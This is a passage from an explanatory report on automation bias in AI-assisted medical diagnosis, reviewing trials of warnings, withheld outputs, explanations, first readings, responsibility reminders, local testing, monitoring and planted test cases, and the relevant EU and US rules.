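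Another option is to divide cases between radiologists and AI. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists learn to weigh AI predictions properly, it is best to give most cases to either a human or the AI alone, and few to a human working with AI. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a similar Norwegian proposal in which the AI reads every mammogram first and a radiologist sees only those it rates as high-risk. On 30,724 past examinations, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

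Radiologists had caught the cancers that the AI would miss if it read the scans alone. The AI might make up for these misses by finding cancers that radiologists overlook, but a study of past scans can't fully test that. That would require a trial that assigned some patients to AI alone. MASAI and the Kenyan trial kept a clinician in charge of every case, so they can't show whether patients would have done better or worse without one.

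## Measures that keep trust in line with reliability

As long as doctors make the final decision, hospitals need them to trust an AI's output about as much as it deserves. Researchers call this calibrated trust. If a doctor's trust is calibrated, about 80% of the outputs she considers 80% likely to be right are in fact right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence.

A clinician with calibrated trust in an AI can still miss its mistakes. Suppose the AI is right for 90% of patients, and she gives every output a 90% chance of being right. Her trust is perfectly calibrated, but she can't tell the right outputs from the wrong ones, so she will probably follow them all. To catch mistakes, she has to trust the AI less in the cases where it is more likely to be wrong.

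Clinicians also have to act on their doubts. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, clinicians, most of them nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

The table lists the main measures, the assumptions they protect and a rough estimate of the time they take.

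| Measure | Assumption it protects | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Warning beside the AI's output | A clinician who catches mistakes | Seconds per case, or minutes if she then checks the output |
| Withholding uncertain outputs | A clinician who catches mistakes | An unaided assessment for each withheld output |
| Explanations | Clinical understanding, and a clinician who catches mistakes | Seconds for a highlighted image, longer for text |
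| Recording a first reading | Independent errors | A full reading of every case |
| Reminder of responsibility | A clinician who catches mistakes | Seconds, when doctor and AI disagree |
| Testing on local patients | Correct construction and clinical understanding | Weeks of staff time before the hospital starts using the AI |
| Monitoring | Correct construction and no tampering | Minutes a day |
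| Planted test cases | A clinician who catches mistakes | One extra case in every few hundred |

None of these protects the scan itself, which needs safeguards such as digital signatures.

### Warnings

After their trial with planted errors, Qazi and colleagues ran another to test whether a warning would help. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI assessed six vignettes and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

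In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, one group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a coloured light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if all three gave 100%.

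Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Planted errors had lowered the average score by 14 points in the earlier trial, so the warnings may have offset roughly half of that loss, though the comparison is loose because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. If the warnings made no difference on the three vignettes with sound advice, the gain on the other three was about 15 points. Neither trial included a group that worked without AI. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the coloured light, because the same physicians saw both.

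The light can also be wrong. One of the three LLMs that rated the advice was GPT-5.1, the model behind ChatGPT-5.1. In the trial, it rated errors that the researchers had added, which may be easier for it to spot than its own. Using models from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. In the primary care study described earlier, all five AI systems got some of the same cases wrong.

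A wrong rating matters most when it makes bad advice look safe. In the earlier example, the AI is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients. The doctor would diagnose 80 of those correctly on her own, but she abandons 27 of her right answers because of the AI. Suppose a warning light is added, and she abandons one right answer in ten when it is red but two in three when it isn't, because she takes the absence of red as reassurance. If the light turns red for 70% of the AI's mistakes, she loses about 22 right answers instead of 27. If it turns red for only half of them, she loses about 31, more than with no light. She might still make fewer mistakes overall, because she would also accept more good advice when the light wasn't red.

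Stating the AI's accuracy has a similar weakness. A model may be less accurate on a particular hospital's patients than on the standard dataset used to test it, so a doctor who reads "92%" may trust it too much.

Doctors may also stop noticing a warning they see every day. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes six prompts and other design changes in patient-record software meant to improve prescribing for older people with diabetes. Adherence to the guideline rose by about five percentage points in two pilot clinics, but the full trial found no effect. The prompts did not concern AI errors, but the result is a reason not to expect a single 75-minute session to yield 7.6 points in a busy clinic.

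### Withholding uncertain outputs

A system can hide a doubtful output instead of warning doctors about it. This is called selective prediction, and it should work well if doctors who see no output behave as though they had no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

The experiment involved 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each saw nine cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or any combination of the three. The clinicians decided whether to treat the patient for each condition. They judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, an AI gave each condition a score from 0 to 100. Half of these cases included at least one score that the researchers marked as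 potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong. One group of clinicians saw those scores, and the other instead saw a message that the model "defers to you".

| For conditions with potentially harmful scores | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
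| Scores withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores removed nearly all the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still failed to give needed treatments about as often as those who saw the wrong scores. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure, failing to treat may do more harm than treating unnecessarily.

A missing score made clinicians less likely to treat, perhaps because they thought it meant the AI had found nothing, as an empty space does on most medical software. Another possible reason is that the conditions with scores came to mind more easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia may settle on heart failure, even though the patient can have both.

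A missing score should count as evidence against a disease only if the system withholds scores more often for patients without the disease than for patients with it. If it withholds them equally often for both, a missing score has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the doctor should ignore it.

Telling clinicians this may not be enough. Before any scores were withheld, they had to tick a box confirming that the AI might or might not have predicted the condition in those cases. Compared with working alone, the rate of missed treatments still rose by two percentage points among those who had used decision-support tools before and by 13 points among the rest. That could mean people learn to interpret a withheld score correctly. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers didn't test whether the difference was due to chance.

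Clinicians always worked through the unaided cases first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later misses, which weakens every comparison with clinicians working alone. The experiment also tested selective prediction under easier conditions than a hospital would provide. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, so they caught every wrong one. A real system has to rely on its own confidence estimates, and it would still display wrong scores that it had rated with high confidence.

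### Explanations

A good explanation would let a doctor see that a system is responding to the wrong thing, such as the type of scanner. An earlier experiment by Jabbour's group tested this with 457 hospital clinicians and the same three causes of respiratory failure. Medical Xpress' *Study finds clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) reports that the clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heatmap showed which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

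The researchers also built models with deliberate shortcuts, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, did not help them recover. It is a lot to expect a clinician deciding on a treatment to notice that a heatmap highlights bone, realise that bone density is a sign of age, and conclude that the model is using age to predict pneumonia.

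Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, gave 92 radiologists 15 mammography examinations with a suggested BI-RADS category for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong. Some radiologists saw only the suggestions, some could also open a heatmap, and some could open a heatmap and a list of features such as the lesion's shape and density. They tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, whatever explanation they had. But a senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand to look like a system's explanations. The experiment shows that a plausible explanation didn't protect radiologists from wrong advice, but it is weaker evidence on whether an accurate explanation of how a real system works would.

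In a second part of the study, radiologists first watched a video about AI's pitfalls, its strengths, or both. The videos also had little effect.

Other experiments have found benefits. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when it came with an explanation. Of these, 34 did better with the explanation, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. For LLMs, the format of the explanation seems to matter. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports on a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, which is how doctors usually write up a difficult case, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

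The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. The public judged whether skin marks were harmless moles or melanomas. An LLM's written explanation made them follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. With the explanation, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong, compared with 8.6 and 14.6 points when they saw only the AI's prediction.

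The physicians had a harder task, which was to name the disease from a photograph alone, in a set that covered 34 conditions. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. Wrong predictions did not significantly change their accuracy. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. Their average gain was 25.8 points without an explanation and 17.7 with an LLM's explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268).

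It is also too early to conclude that physicians resist wrong advice. Their accuracy was only 11.5%, so they had few right answers that wrong advice could overturn. If wrong predictions had overturned a third of those answers, as in the lung pathology study, accuracy would have fallen by less than four points, a drop that could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size. The comparison with 320 medical students is somewhat better evidence, because the students had the same task and deferred to the AI more.

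The physicians' larger problem was relying on the AI too little. The AI was right in about 79% of the cases, so copying its answers would have more than doubled their score. Their accuracy rose much more, from 16.1% to about 60%, when any of their three listed diagnoses counted, so many probably listed the AI's answer second or third.

### Recording a first reading

A doctor can keep the AI from influencing her first answer by writing down her own diagnosis before she sees its output. This makes her errors more independent of the AI's, but both can still make the same error because the case is hard or because the AI learned from similar doctors' labels.

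Xu and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to give their own diagnosis first or to see the AI's first. Among those who received an LLM's explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. Xu, quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, calls this a form of automation bias. But the study classed physicians as deferential if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. There were usually only two or three such cases, and at an accuracy of 11.5%, about three-quarters of physicians would have got them all wrong without AI. The order also made no significant difference to final accuracy, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

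A first reading is therefore easier to justify for other reasons. It gives the hospital a record of what each doctor concluded without the AI, which most experiments on automation bias lacked. With a few hundred records and the eventual diagnoses, a hospital could work out how often the AI leads doctors to abandon right answers, how often it leads them to correct wrong ones, and how much its errors overlap with theirs. In the United States, a first reading may also help a doctor in front of a jury.

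Reading every scan properly before seeing the AI's tag uses up much of the time that AI might save. In the German screening study, radiologists saved 14 seconds per scan tagged "normal". If the tag accounts for all of that saving, reading the scans first would add about 13 minutes per 100 scans overall.

Having doctors read an image before they see the AI's result doesn't stop the AI from making them overconfident afterwards. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* suggests that residents who became more confident in their first reading without changing it may have been passively reassured rather than looking at the image again.

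### Who is responsible, and when to check

Hospitals could also remind doctors that they are responsible for the diagnosis. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested three ways of assigning responsibility with 96 physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed ten vignettes, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise the diagnosis. One group read that they bore full responsibility, another that they shared it equally with the AI's developers, and a third that it would depend on the situation, with a reminder whenever they and the AI disagreed. A control group had none of these arrangements.

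| Group (24 physicians each) | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Reminder on disagreement | 0.717 | 0.040 |

Reminders at the moment of disagreement led to about one more correct diagnosis in ten (p = 0.004), while telling physicians in advance that they were fully responsible had no measurable effect. This fits the idea that sharing responsibility makes people less careful, but Liu and Wu didn't measure how responsible anyone felt. It is hard to explain why physicians in both the equal-responsibility and reminder groups agreed with the AI more and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, yet only the reminder group became more accurate. The trial had 24 physicians in each group and needs to be repeated before a hospital relies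 on it.

The reminders also don't cover agreement, which is the case that matters most for a confirming AI. When a physician's first diagnosis matched the AI's, the program went straight to the next vignette, so it couldn't have helped with a mistake that both had made.

Doctors can recheck cases where they agree with the AI too, but it makes sense to reserve this for the kinds of case where a hospital knows that doctors and AI tend to make the same mistakes. In the worked example with 1,000 patients, when the doctor's and the AI's errors were independent, they agreed on 804 patients and were both wrong about 12 of them, so she would have to recheck 67 agreements for each shared mistake. If the AI repeated half of her errors, they would agree on 900 patients and both be wrong about 60, or one in 15. Even then, she would find a mistake only if she judged the case correctly the second time.

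Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who questioned what Qazi's first trial showed about automation bias, propose a similar approach in *Trust, Scrutiny, or Collaboration?* (2026). Their framework has four zones of interaction and uses performance to determine how a doctor and an AI should work together. The earlier results show why one rule for every case would be wasteful. The lung pathologists would have done better to defer to their AI, whereas a doctor using MIRA has good reason to question a diagnosis of pneumonia.

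It is hard to know which zone a patient belongs in before anyone has the diagnosis. A doctor who suspects a blood clot in the lung might look up how well the AI does on clots and decide to trust it. But if the patient actually has a torn aorta, the doctor needed to know how well the AI does on torn aortas.

### Checks that hospitals can run

All of these measures require effort from doctors while they are working. A hospital can take on part of that effort by testing the system on its own patients before anyone relies on it, as the radiology societies' joint statement recommends. Brady and colleagues add that developers of opaque systems may need to provide stronger evidence, including tests at several centres and in settings like those where doctors will use the product.

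Testing an AI locally requires many patients. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about eight percentage points, a hospital needs about 96 patients with the disease. In breast screening, where about one woman in 100 has cancer, that means nearly 10,000 women. A hospital with good records can use old scans with known outcomes, which takes weeks instead of a year or more. It should also compare results between scanners and groups of patients to check whether the AI relies on shortcuts, and each comparison needs its own set of patients with the disease.

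After that, someone has to keep monitoring the software. The easiest check is to count how many scans it marks. In the earlier screening example, it marked 10.7% of scans, or about 21 in a day of 200. By the three-standard-deviation rule that laboratories use for their analysers, fewer than 9 or more than 34 marked scans in a day would be a reason to stop and investigate. This check could catch an update that changed the threshold or a fault that sent blank images to the software. But if the software's sensitivity fell from 80% to 40%, the count would drop by less than one scan a day, because so few of the women screened have cancer. Detecting that fall would require following up patients or testing the software on a fixed set of old cases with known cancers.

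Neither check tests the radiologist, so a hospital could also plant cases in the worklist, such as an old scan with a cancer that the software misses, and see whether she finds it. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of bags. With planted cases, the radiologist would also encounter the software's misses more often, which might keep her searching the whole scan.

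One planted case in 200 would add about half a percent to a radiologist's reading time. The hospital would have to tell her about it soon afterwards and keep the case out of real patients' records. It should also be careful about judging individuals. If a radiologist found 14 of 20 planted cancers, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 48% and 85%, so the results would be better evidence about the department than about her.

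### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output ("automation bias" in the Act's wording), interpret that output correctly, and disregard or override it. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. The EU postponed these duties in 2026, and for medical devices they are now due to apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

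The video about AI's pitfalls and the experiment by Gaube and colleagues both suggest that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care quality, notes more broadly that human oversight assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. A developer could meet the duty to make doctors aware of automation bias with a paragraph in the manual, but a hospital would need measurements to know whether its doctors can actually overrule the system.

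US law puts more weight on explanations. Under a 2016 statute, software that supports clinicians' decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must give recommendations to a health professional. Fourth, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's current guidance, from January 2026, advises developers to describe the software's logic, data and testing in plain language. The agency also says it won't enforce the device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

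Mammography software analyses images, so it remains a regulated device. An LLM that suggests diagnoses from a written case could qualify for the exemption if it shows its reasons. But in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians still followed an LLM's wrong answers when they could inspect its sources.
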